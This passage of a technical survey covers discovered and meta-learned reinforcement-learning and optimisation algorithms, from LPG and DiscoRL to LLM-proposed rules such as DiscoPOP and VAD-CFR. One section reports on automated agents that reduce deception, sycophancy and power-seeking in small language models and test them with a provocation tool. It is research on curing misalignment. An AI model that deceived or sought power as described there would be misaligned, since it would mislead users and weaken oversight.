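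*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) reports that Evolved Policy Gradients on average beat PPO, a widely used hand-designed method, but that its results varied much more. Lu and colleagues do not expect it to work well on tasks whose dynamics differ greatly from those of its meta-training tasks. MetaGenRL (2019), which used meta-gradients, could transfer from a few simulated robots to others in the same simulator, but according to Lu and colleagues it did not improve on DDPG, the hand-designed algorithm it was built on.

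Both methods relied on a hand-designed value function, an estimate of future return. In 2020, Oh and colleagues tried to do without one. Agents trained by their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) output a policy $\pi$ and a *prediction vector* $y$, a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. For each step of experience, the rule network outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$. The agent's weights $\theta$ then change in proportion to

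$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; -\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\bigr)\right].$$

The first term makes the chosen action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The second term moves the prediction towards its target, and $\alpha_y$ controls the strength of this update.

The rule network is an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. It runs backwards from the last step of a segment to the first, so the output for each step can depend on the rewards that followed. Its inputs are the reward, a marker for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the predictions for the current and next situations. Because it never receives the screen or a list of actions, the same network can train agents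 on games with very different screens and actions.

Agents updated their weights every 20 steps, while most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps. A reward that came after a 20-step segment could therefore affect that segment's update only through the predictions. To earn high returns, the outer loop had to find something useful for $y$ to predict and a way to correct earlier predictions using later ones. This kind of correction is called *bootstrapping*, and temporal-difference learning is the standard example.

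Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy environments, ten of them grid worlds with objects to collect and five of them short chains of states where the first action determined a reward at the end. LPG learned better than A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on most of them. A variant that learned only the policy part of the rule and used an ordinary value function did much worse than LPG. A small network could recover true values from LPG's prediction vector $y$ almost as accurately as from ordinary value estimates. It could also recover values for smaller discount factors, which a single value estimate could not provide.

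The outer search became very unstable without penalties on extreme targets and overconfident predictions. The best step size also differed between environments, so a rule network with a fixed step size received contradictory meta-gradients, some pushing toward larger updates and others toward smaller ones. Oh and colleagues solved this with a bandit algorithm that chose the step size for each environment during the outer search, but a person still had to choose it for a new task.

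LPG then trained agents on Atari games, which were more complex than any environment used in its meta-training. The agents reached superhuman scores on 14 games, but LPG still performed worse than A2C overall. Adding more toy environments to meta-training increased the number of games with superhuman scores, and the delayed-reward chains helped a great deal. This suggested that the range of meta-training tasks was limiting the rule's performance.

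### Turning a rule network into a formula

Lu and colleagues used a network to replace only the part of PPO that limits how far the policy can change in one round of updates. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ be the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others, but it removes the incentive to change it further once $\rho$ has moved a set distance from 1, often 0.2.

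PPO belongs to a family of methods called mirror learning, which maximise $\rho A$ minus a penalty $f(\rho, A)$, known as the *drift function*. If the penalty is never negative, and is zero and flat at $\rho = 1$, a theorem guarantees that the policy never gets worse and eventually becomes optimal, provided that each maximisation is exact. Lu and colleagues represented the penalty with a small network that satisfies the conditions on the penalty whatever its weights. They started it close to PPO's penalty and used evolution strategies to maximise the agent's return at the end of training. They trained it only on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

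They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), plotted its slope, and wrote down a formula with the same main features. This became Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

$$f(\rho,A)=\begin{cases}\max\bigl(0,\;(\rho-1)A-2\tanh\frac{(\rho-1)A}{2}\bigr) & A\ge 0\\[4pt] \max\bigl(0,\;A\ln\rho-0.6\tanh\frac{A\ln\rho}{0.6}\bigr) & A<0\end{cases}$$

The slope of $\rho A - f$ shows which way an update pushes the action's probability. Positive values push it up.

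| Advantage $A$ | Ratio $\rho$ | Push under PPO (threshold 0.2) | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

For good actions, DPO keeps pushing where PPO stops, but it pushes less when the advantage is extreme, since a very large advantage may be an estimation error. The last row shows *rollback*. With an advantage of −1, the push changes sign at a ratio of about 0.56, so an action that has lost more than 44% of its probability gets some of it back. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that currently look bad. Policies trained with LPO and DPO stayed more varied than PPO's, although neither method includes the variety bonus that people often add by hand.

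LPO and DPO beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots, with PPO's settings unchanged and ten runs per method. DPO performed as well as the network it came from. The network's plot also had sharp spikes near $\rho = 1$, but adding them to the formula did not improve performance, so they were probably artefacts. Lu and colleagues warn that the rule may have fitted details of the particular PPO program they used.

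Much of the success came from starting near PPO. Lu and colleagues also trained a drift network from scratch on several robots, and the result was much worse. This training used 350 accelerator chips for two days, while the version that started near PPO used four chips. The network trained from scratch rediscovered PPO's cut-off, but only for negative advantages. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, so more computation might have narrowed the gap.

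### Rules that use the remaining training time

In the two-variable example of short-horizon bias, the best step size depended on how many updates were left. LPG and LPO don't receive this information, so they update an agent the same way whether its training is about to end or has just begun. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) added this information as an input to both. If an agent will train for $N$ steps and has completed $n$, both rule networks receive $n/N$, and LPG also receives $\log N$.

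With the new inputs, LPG achieved higher final returns on held-out grid worlds at every training length tested. On a task with sparse rewards, it reached the best score in an eighth of the steps. Agents with longer training budgets usually scored lower at any given step than agents with shorter ones, but they finished higher because they explored for longer. Giving the original LPG a hand-designed learning-rate schedule made little difference.

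Early in training, the modified LPO network was optimistic, in that it kept raising the probability of good actions and used rollback on bad ones. By the end, it did the opposite, restraining increases for good actions and letting the probability of bad ones fall freely. Jackson and colleagues trained it only on a simplified version of Space Invaders, yet it beat LPO and PPO across a range of simplified Atari games and simulated robots, though it often overtook PPO only near the end of training. These comparisons used three runs per method.

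The choice of outer loop mattered as much as the inputs. Jackson and colleagues trained their version of LPG with evolution strategies, which scored each rule by the agent's return after its entire training. To reduce noise, they tested each pair of opposite changes to the rule on the same task and recorded only which one did better. Using meta-gradients through a short window of updates gave lower returns for every training length. The resulting rule's updates changed as training progressed, but in almost the same way whether the agent had a short or long time to train, which short-horizon bias would explain.

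### DiscoRL

Oh and colleagues returned to the LPG approach with far more computation and harder tasks, and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature* in 2025. They named two versions of the rule, Disco57 and Disco103, after the number of environments used to discover each.

A DiscoRL agent has five outputs:

- a policy $\pi(s)$;
- a prediction vector $y(s)$ for the current situation, with no preset meaning;
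- a prediction vector $z(s,a)$ for each action, also with no preset meaning;
- an ordinary action value $q(s,a)$, the expected return from an action;
- an auxiliary policy prediction $p(s,a)$ for each action.

The vectors in the released version have 600 entries, compared with LPG's 30. As in LPG, an LSTM runs backwards over short segments of experience, taking in the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes. It produces targets for the policy and both prediction vectors. The agent then reduces the loss

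$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{u\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(\hat u,u_\theta)\;+\;L_{\text{aux}}\Bigr],$$

where $u$ stands in turn for the policy and the two prediction vectors, a hat marks a target, and $D$ is a measure like the KL divergence in the slot-machine example. The last term trains $q$ and $p$, whose targets people defined by hand. A separate memory in the rule network lasts for the agent's whole lifetime, so what happened in earlier updates can influence later ones.

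Targets give the rule more freedom than a single learned loss. The target for a prediction can depend on other predictions made later in the segment, so the rule can learn to bootstrap without being given a formula for it. The policy's target can also depend on the predictions, so the outer loop can improve the policy by making the predictions more useful.

Discovery begins with a randomly initialized rule network and a large population of agents. Each agent learns in its own environment, but all use the same rule. After 20 updates, the program measures how well the agents perform and calculates each agent's meta-gradient through all 20 updates. It averages the meta-gradients over the population and uses the result to adjust the rule. The agents then resume learning from where they left off.

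Agents also have limited lifetimes (20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps in DiscoRL), after which agents with fresh weights replace them. Without replacements, the population would soon consist entirely of experienced agents, and the outer loop would stop improving the early part of learning. Resets let DiscoRL cover every stage of training, but they do not lengthen the 20-update window, so each meta-gradient still captures only short-term effects, as in the version of LPG that failed to adapt to its training length.

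### How well DiscoRL performed

The learning rule Disco57 was discovered using 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, reports an Atari score of 13.86, higher than that of any earlier published learning rule. The score is an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The score is not directly comparable with the median scores of STACX and similar agents.

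The discovery run used 128 agents and 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three full experiments on each. This is a small effort compared with years of research by hand, but the figures cover only one discovery run and exclude the work of designing the method.

New agents achieved the 13.86 score, but on the same games the outer loop had used to tune the rule. Results on benchmarks not used in discovery are therefore better evidence that the learning rule is general. Disco57 beat the published methods it was compared with on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. On NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without extra rewards or subtasks designed for the game. Oh and colleagues also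 report that the rule works for agents that have many more weights and train on much more data than those used to discover it.

For Disco103, Oh and colleagues added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, to the discovery environments. Disco103 scored about the same as Disco57 on Atari and higher on the other reported benchmarks. It reached human-level performance on Crafter and came close to the best published result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. MuZero, a hand-designed agent that plans with a learned model of the game, had achieved that result.

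Disco103's enlarged training set included ProcGen and DMLab-30, so its improvement there could come from that training. Its gains on Crafter and Sokoban, which were outside the set, are stronger evidence that it transfers better than Disco57. Those gains could come from the greater variety of environments or from the larger scale of the search, since discovering Disco103 also took 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours, nearly twice the core-hours of Disco57.

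In an experiment in the *Nature* paper, a rule discovered on 57 grid worlds did much worse on Atari than one discovered on 57 Atari games. The number of environments is therefore not all that matters, and simple ones may never present the problems that a rule has to handle in a complex game. Some of the gap must also come from familiarity, because the Atari-trained rule was tested on the same games used to discover it. Together with the results on Crafter and Sokoban, the experiment is good evidence that richer environments help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from their complexity and how much from their similarity to the test.

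### What DiscoRL's predictions contain

Oh and colleagues analysed Disco57's prediction vectors to see whether they were just ordinary values in another form. The predictions often rose sharply before important events, such as a large reward. They also contained information about the policy's future *entropy* (how evenly the agent will spread its choices over the available actions), which an ordinary value estimate isn't trained to predict. The predictions also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did.

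Changing later predictions strongly affected the targets for earlier ones. Meta-training had thus produced a form of bootstrapping, as it had in LPG, but for quantities that people had not chosen. This is a bigger discovery than a new coefficient in the DQN loss, but the analysis leaves most of the rule unexplained, and nobody has reduced DiscoRL to a two-line formula like DPO.

### What people still had to supply

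DiscoRL also kept the value function, a human concept that LPG had removed. Its agents still learn an ordinary action value with hand-defined targets, and in the *Nature* paper's tests, a rule discovered without it did clearly worse. People also designed the agent's outputs, the form of the loss and the outer loop. The system therefore discovered how to use and extend a value function, and the search for a replacement is unfinished. LPG succeeded without a value function, but on much easier tasks.

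The rule network's weights were frozen for the tests on new benchmarks, which the project page calls zero-shot, but the agents' step size was tuned on those benchmarks. The scores therefore don't show how well the rule works on a task without tuning. Competing methods usually get some tuning too, so this weakens the comparison less than it weakens the claim that the rule transfers unchanged. The paper also used few random seeds, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The main benchmarks are all games with a fixed list of actions, so success on them doesn't show that the rule can control a robot with continuous movements.

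### Independent tests in 2026

Oh and colleagues released Disco103's weights and code, and other researchers began testing it on smaller tasks. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied what the lifetime memory does. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change the best way to play, but it changes the numbers that go into the update. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained the agent to play well with rewards multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule failed when rewards were smaller than normal.

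The memory helped less on a longer version of Catch, and resetting it made little difference on a simplified Breakout. Still, in this experiment the memory performed a useful function that nobody had programmed into it, the kind of adjustment people usually make by adding a separate normalisation step.

In another test, Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions halfway through training. Disco103 recovered better than DQN in the first comparison because DQN stored up to 100,000 past steps and kept training on experience from before the change. When Luo reduced this store to 28,672 steps to match Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly better, and deleting all its old experience at the moment of the change increased its lead.

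Luo also tried the rule on the full Atari version of Pong, where all 30 runs stayed close to the worst possible score. In the runs he examined after a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network output only zeros. A fault in the agent or its settings could cause this, and DiscoRL's own agents trained for up to 200 million steps, so the failure is weak evidence against the published Atari scores. It does show that the released rule doesn't automatically work in a new set-up.

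In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale, replacing the human-designed games with 16 random ones. In these games, untrained neural networks determined what each action did and how much reward the agent received. Gaspard kept only games in which a relative of DQN could learn to beat simple repeated actions. The outer loop used 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the roughly 34 billion used to discover Disco57.

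The resulting rule then trained new agents on six familiar tasks, alongside the untrained rule network, the released Disco103 and DQN. Agents received a short list of numbers instead of images and trained for four million steps. These are average scores over five agents, and higher is better:

| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
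| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule beat the untrained network on all six games, as well as on the 16 training games and four more random ones. Even a small discovery run on artificial games can therefore produce a rule that transfers to some extent. But the rule came from a single run, and individual agents' scores varied widely. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

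The Disco103 column is a check on the claim that a discovered rule beats hand-designed ones. Disco103 did worse than DQN, a method from 2015, on four of the six tasks. The conditions were very different from those in the *Nature* paper, with small agents, no images, short training and the same step size of 0.01 for every task. The two sets of results could both be right if Disco103 is strong in settings like those where it was discovered, or after tuning, and ordinary elsewhere.

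Disco103 also came from environments with only one learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train agents alongside partners that were learning at the same time. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, its return was 0.12 lower than before training.

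Longer training gave better results. After about a million steps, Disco103 did better than MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, MAPPO scored 18.5 with its own partner but 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, with whom Disco103 scored 10.0. Luo and Li found that MAPPO's agents had settled into fixed routines and often collided with partners who did not share them.

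Other researchers have trained rule networks for several players from the start. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a recurrent network that updates a player after each match of a repeated game, using the payoff table and the player's own record of both sides' moves. The method applies the rule twice, the second time with the names of the two actions swapped, and averages the results so that the update can't depend on which action is listed first.

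## Language models as the outer search

A large language model can propose learning rules that are readable and likely to run, because it has learned from a large amount of published code and research. Random edits to programs also produced readable rules, such as Lion, but that search had to discard almost everything it tried. Rule networks such as DiscoRL's avoid that waste, but people can't read them.

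### How the loop works

The outer loop repeats four steps:

1. A program sends the language model one or more earlier rules, as code, along with their scores.
2. The model writes a new rule or edits an old one.
3. An evaluator checks that the code runs, trains agents with it and measures how well they do.
4. An archive stores the rule and its score, and the program draws on the archive for the next prompt.

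The language model's own weights normally stay fixed. Its proposals can still improve, because later prompts contain better rules.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve divides its archive of programs into separate populations called islands. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), the system picks a promising parent program in each cycle, prompts a language model to edit it, and runs the result in an isolated environment. If programs have several scores, the system chooses each parent using one score picked at random, so programs with different strengths survive.

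Random mutation would need two lucky edits to turn the slot-machine update $\alpha(r-Q)$ into $(r-Q)/(n+2)$. A language model might propose the whole formula in its first reply, because the formula is a standard result in statistics textbooks. Training on such textbooks also makes the model less likely to propose a formula that none of them contains.

As a result, far fewer candidates need training. Each search for Lion trained tens of thousands of programs, while searches with language models typically test tens, according to Goldie and colleagues. Generating a proposal with a language model takes more computation than making a random edit, but in reinforcement learning, training the agents usually takes the most. These counts somewhat understate what searches with language models require, since they leave out the computation that trained the model and the human research it learned from.

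### DiscoPOP

An early example searched for a loss that trains language models themselves. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, worked with pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person had preferred one answer, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability before this training. Then

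$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, $\rho$ is about 1.39. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (unrelated to Discovered Policy Optimisation), minimises $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, where $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point.

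GPT-4 received several known losses with their scores and proposed new ones. Each loss that passed a basic check trained a model with seven billion weights, and GPT-4 then graded that model's conversations on a benchmark called MT-Bench. After about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues selected seven for further tests and named one of them DiscoPOP:

$$L = (1-s)\,\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + s\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\rho/0.05}}.$$

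Both parts are familiar. The first is the standard loss, and the second is an exponential loss that takes over as $\rho$ rises. The way they combine is unusual, as the values for $\beta = 0.05$, the setting used in the search, show:

| $\rho$ | Standard loss | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.35 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.45 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

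The standard loss falls steadily as the model moves towards the preferred answer. DiscoPOP instead rises as $\rho$ goes from about −2.35 to 1.45, so in that range gradient descent pushes the model towards the rejected answer. Every pair starts within that range, at $\rho = 0$. Lu and colleagues suggest that this might help by adding randomness or by changing which pairs the model learns from first.

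On AlpacaEval, a benchmark not used in the search, a judge preferred DiscoPOP's answers to GPT-4's 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the standard loss, each with a standard error of about one point. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than the standard loss at summarizing forum posts. The loss that scored highest in the search, a different blend, got 10.7% on AlpacaEval, below the standard loss. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven by search score. Lu and colleagues chose it partly for its results on the new tasks, so those results slightly overstate how well it works.

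DiscoPOP also depends on the value of $\beta$, which was always 0.05 during the search in which GPT-4 found it. In a test on film reviews, training struggled when $\beta$ was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more.

### Complete update rules

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to write an agent's whole update rule, including any extra networks it trained, rather than only a loss. The policy network and optimiser stayed the same. Each mutation rewrote one meaningful component of a rule, because smaller edits rarely helped and often broke training. For crossover, the model combined two rules, and the program favoured pairs with different code to avoid repeatedly merging near-copies.

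To push the search away from familiar algorithms, the researchers banned temporal-difference learning, bootstrapped value targets and *actor–critic* designs, in which a learned value estimate guides changes to the policy. Each candidate trained 25 agents, five on each of five tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, and a search lasted ten generations. Training 20,000 candidates, the low end for a Lion search, would have required 500,000 runs.

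The choice of language model mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2's searches ended with a fitness between 0.65 and 0.69 out of 1, and Claude's between 0.37 and 0.47. The best rule from each GPT-5.2 search learned a model of the environment and used it to plan a few steps ahead. One of them, CG-FPD, trains the policy to copy the plans. The other, DF-CWP-CP, improves the policy by differentiating through the simulated steps. These are average best scores over five agents, with SAC as a standard hand-designed method for continuous movements:

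| Task | Part of the search? | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | – | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −64 | – | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Reacher | No | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Walker2D | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

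On the new tasks, the evolved rules clearly won on Swimmer, lost to SAC on the three others shown, and tied with every other method at the maximum score on a fifth. These results show the rules at their best, because Sygkounas and colleagues tuned each rule's constants on every task, including the new ones, and used each agent's best snapshot, although many agents got worse before training ended.

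Planning with a learned model is an established approach, so the ban mostly changed which known ideas the search relied on. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine existing mechanisms. When they added a learned value estimate, one of the banned ideas, to CG-FPD's planner, its best score on a lunar-landing task fell from 241 to 195, though results varied less between runs. The ban therefore does not seem to have hurt this rule's performance much.

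### Algorithms for games with hidden information

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard way of solving games such as poker. CFR refines a strategy over many rounds of self-play. At each decision point, it adds up the *regret* for every action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Finally, it outputs an average of the strategies from all rounds.

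The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could rewrite the code for adding up regrets, turning them into a strategy and averaging the strategies. The meta-objective was low *exploitability* after 1,000 rounds on four small games. Exploitability is the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best reply. The best program, VAD-CFR, beat every hand-designed method in the comparison on 15 of 18 games. The 18 included the four games from the search.

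VAD-CFR was also complicated, so Li and colleagues removed parts of it to find out which ones mattered. These are typical changes in exploitability, where higher is worse:

| Change to VAD-CFR | Games from the search | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the adjustment for fluctuating regrets | 7 times higher | 7% higher |
| Remove the boost to new regrets | 9 times higher | 60% higher |
| Remove the delay before averaging | 180,000 times higher | 100 times higher |
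| Keep only three core parts | 6 times higher | 24% lower |

The adjustment for fluctuating regrets, which gave VAD-CFR (Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR) its name, was therefore largely a fit to the four training games. The simplified version, WOP-CFR, still leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, anticipates the next regrets when choosing a strategy, and discounts negative regret totals much more than positive ones. At round 100, it keeps 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one, so it soon retries actions that did badly early on.

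WOP-CFR may be overfitted to its test conditions. The 500-round delay is half the length of a test run, and a run shorter than the delay would produce no average strategy. The tests that guided the simplification also included the new games, so the 24% improvement is not fully independent evidence. All the results came from a single AlphaEvolve run, and three types of game appeared in both sets of games.

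The same procedure worked for a second family of algorithms, which solve a game by building up a population of strategies. Again, the simplified version did slightly better on new games than the evolved one. Li and colleagues conclude that language models are most useful for proposing combinations of mechanisms, which researchers then test and simplify. Researchers had needed the same kind of judgement to turn the LPO network into a two-line formula.

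### Proposals compared with neural rules

Goldie and colleagues compared language-model proposals with other ways of finding a rule. To generate the proposals, they used the DiscoPOP procedure with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and started each search from a known algorithm. The main alternative was to train a rule network, usually with evolution strategies. They also tried *distillation*, which trains a second network to imitate the rule network on made-up inputs, and a search for a short formula that reproduces the rule network's outputs. Neither of these two methods needs further agent training, apart from occasional checks.

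Most searches meta-trained on either the simulated robot Ant or four simplified Atari games, and the researchers then tested the rules on a wider set of tasks. The simple optimiser in the comparison used the current weight, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. OPEN, a more elaborate optimiser, also used information such as how much training remained and how inactive each neuron was.

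| What the search replaced | Language model on training tasks | Language model on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's drift function | Worse than the neural rules | Best |
| A simple optimiser with 8 inputs | Best | Best |
| OPEN, with 20 inputs | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with a memory | Behind the original network | Better than the original network |
| LPG | Not tested | Not tested |

The proposals transferred well largely because they differed little from algorithms already known to work on many tasks. Those for the drift function stayed close to PPO, and the best replacement for the version of OPEN with a memory was very similar to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. The neural rules had more freedom to fit the training tasks, which improved their results on those tasks but often worsened them on others.

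With OPEN's unfamiliar inputs, the language model often wrote code that failed to run, although the prompt explained the inputs and gave their shapes and ranges. In the version with a memory, the model found the good optimiser early in the search, and later attempts to use more of the inputs made it much worse. Goldie and colleagues could not use the method for LPG because no known algorithm had the right form to start from.

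Distilling a network into another of the same size sometimes improved transfer slightly and had little downside, except for OPEN with a memory, where it did badly. Fitting a formula worked for the drift function but failed for rules with more inputs, and two of the resulting optimisers produced invalid numbers on new tasks. These failures count against the idea that a rule transfers better simply because it is a formula.

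Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when the inputs are few and easy to understand, a good starting algorithm exists, and the result can be tuned on each new task. The last condition matters because they tuned the proposed optimisers' learning rates separately for every test task. Each method had only one meta-training run. o3-mini failed with 20 inputs, but this is weak evidence about what the much stronger models that now exist can do.

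### Automated alignment researchers

Several agents can also divide the search among themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave each team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one of ten flaws to fix in a small language model, such as deception or *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents shared a survey of earlier research. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly wrote up a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted the result for the others. A method could change the loss, the training data or both, but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

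The meta-objective combined three to five benchmarks per flaw. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

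The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden for each flaw, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The team then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so the better evidence comes from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods improved Petri results for almost every flaw and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those in the search. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, much as Chalmers's formulas had failed when they evolved on a single task.

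For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the flaws, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure benefited from luck because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference to their results.

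The agents relied heavily on published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly direct preference optimisation, which DiscoPOP modifies. In two extra runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only proposals that another language model rated as novel. The more novel method did much better on Petri for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

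In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine agents worked on a different training problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels.

### Changing the algorithm or only its settings

An agent that can edit a whole training program may still do little more than tune it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Agents received ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm, and had four hours on one GPU to improve each codebase. An evaluator that the agents could not access then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours. The original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.

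The average score was 0.166, and 124 of 290 attempts did worse than the original code. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, which is about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 0.191 and Kimi K3 with 0.174. These scores date from August 2026.

A separate language model classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only things like training length, learning rate or which snapshot to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through its loss, update rule, data or learning signal. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Stronger systems changed how the model learned more often, so the difference does not measure the benefit of those changes alone.

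Giving the language models more room to reason made them more likely to change how the trained model learned. The share of submissions that did so rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues also cite an experiment with a short training script, in which an agent's edits behaved like hyperparameter search and did worse than CMA-ES.

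Even the boldest submissions used known methods. One task used reinforcement learning to train a language model to solve Sokoban puzzles. The submissions with perfect scores instead generated puzzles, calculated the best moves and trained the model to imitate them. This was a real change of algorithm, and a sensible one where a program can calculate the right answer, but imitation learning is not new. This task also accounts for much of the benefit of changing the algorithm. Without it, the two averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

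Explicit instructions can push an agent towards larger changes. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used one agent to edit an optimiser's code and a second to rewrite both agents' instructions. The optimiser minimised mathematical functions rather than training agents. In its initial version, a small neural network adjusted two settings of a standard evolutionary search.

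At step 4, the second agent told the first to replace the evolutionary search instead of adjusting it. The result resembled SHADE, an existing hand-designed method, and the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920. Later attempts did worse, and the second agent banned minor edits. At step 63, after a change of instructions, the first agent gave the network information about the search's progress and added local search from other optimisers. The score reached 0.971. These changes were structural, though again most of the parts were familiar.

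In the final comparison, the evolved optimiser scored 0.967 out of 1, and the best existing method scored 0.894. Yu and colleagues call this a 121.7% improvement, but they measure both methods' gains from the weakest competitor's score of 0.834. That competitor, CMA-ES, beat the evolved optimiser on six of the 16 test functions and came last only because it failed almost completely on one. Without that function, it would have ranked above most of the other existing methods, though still well below the evolved optimiser. The search had also scored its candidates on the test set, so the result is partly due to selection. Stronger evidence comes from tests on other versions of the functions and on drone route planning, where the evolved optimiser did better than three earlier learned optimisers without retraining.

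## Search procedures that modify themselves

An outer loop has settings and procedures of its own. Meta-gradient methods need an outer learning rate, for example, and AlphaEvolve needs a way to choose which program to edit next. People usually design these parts and keep them fixed. A second outer loop could tune them, but as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026), each added level would need tuning too.

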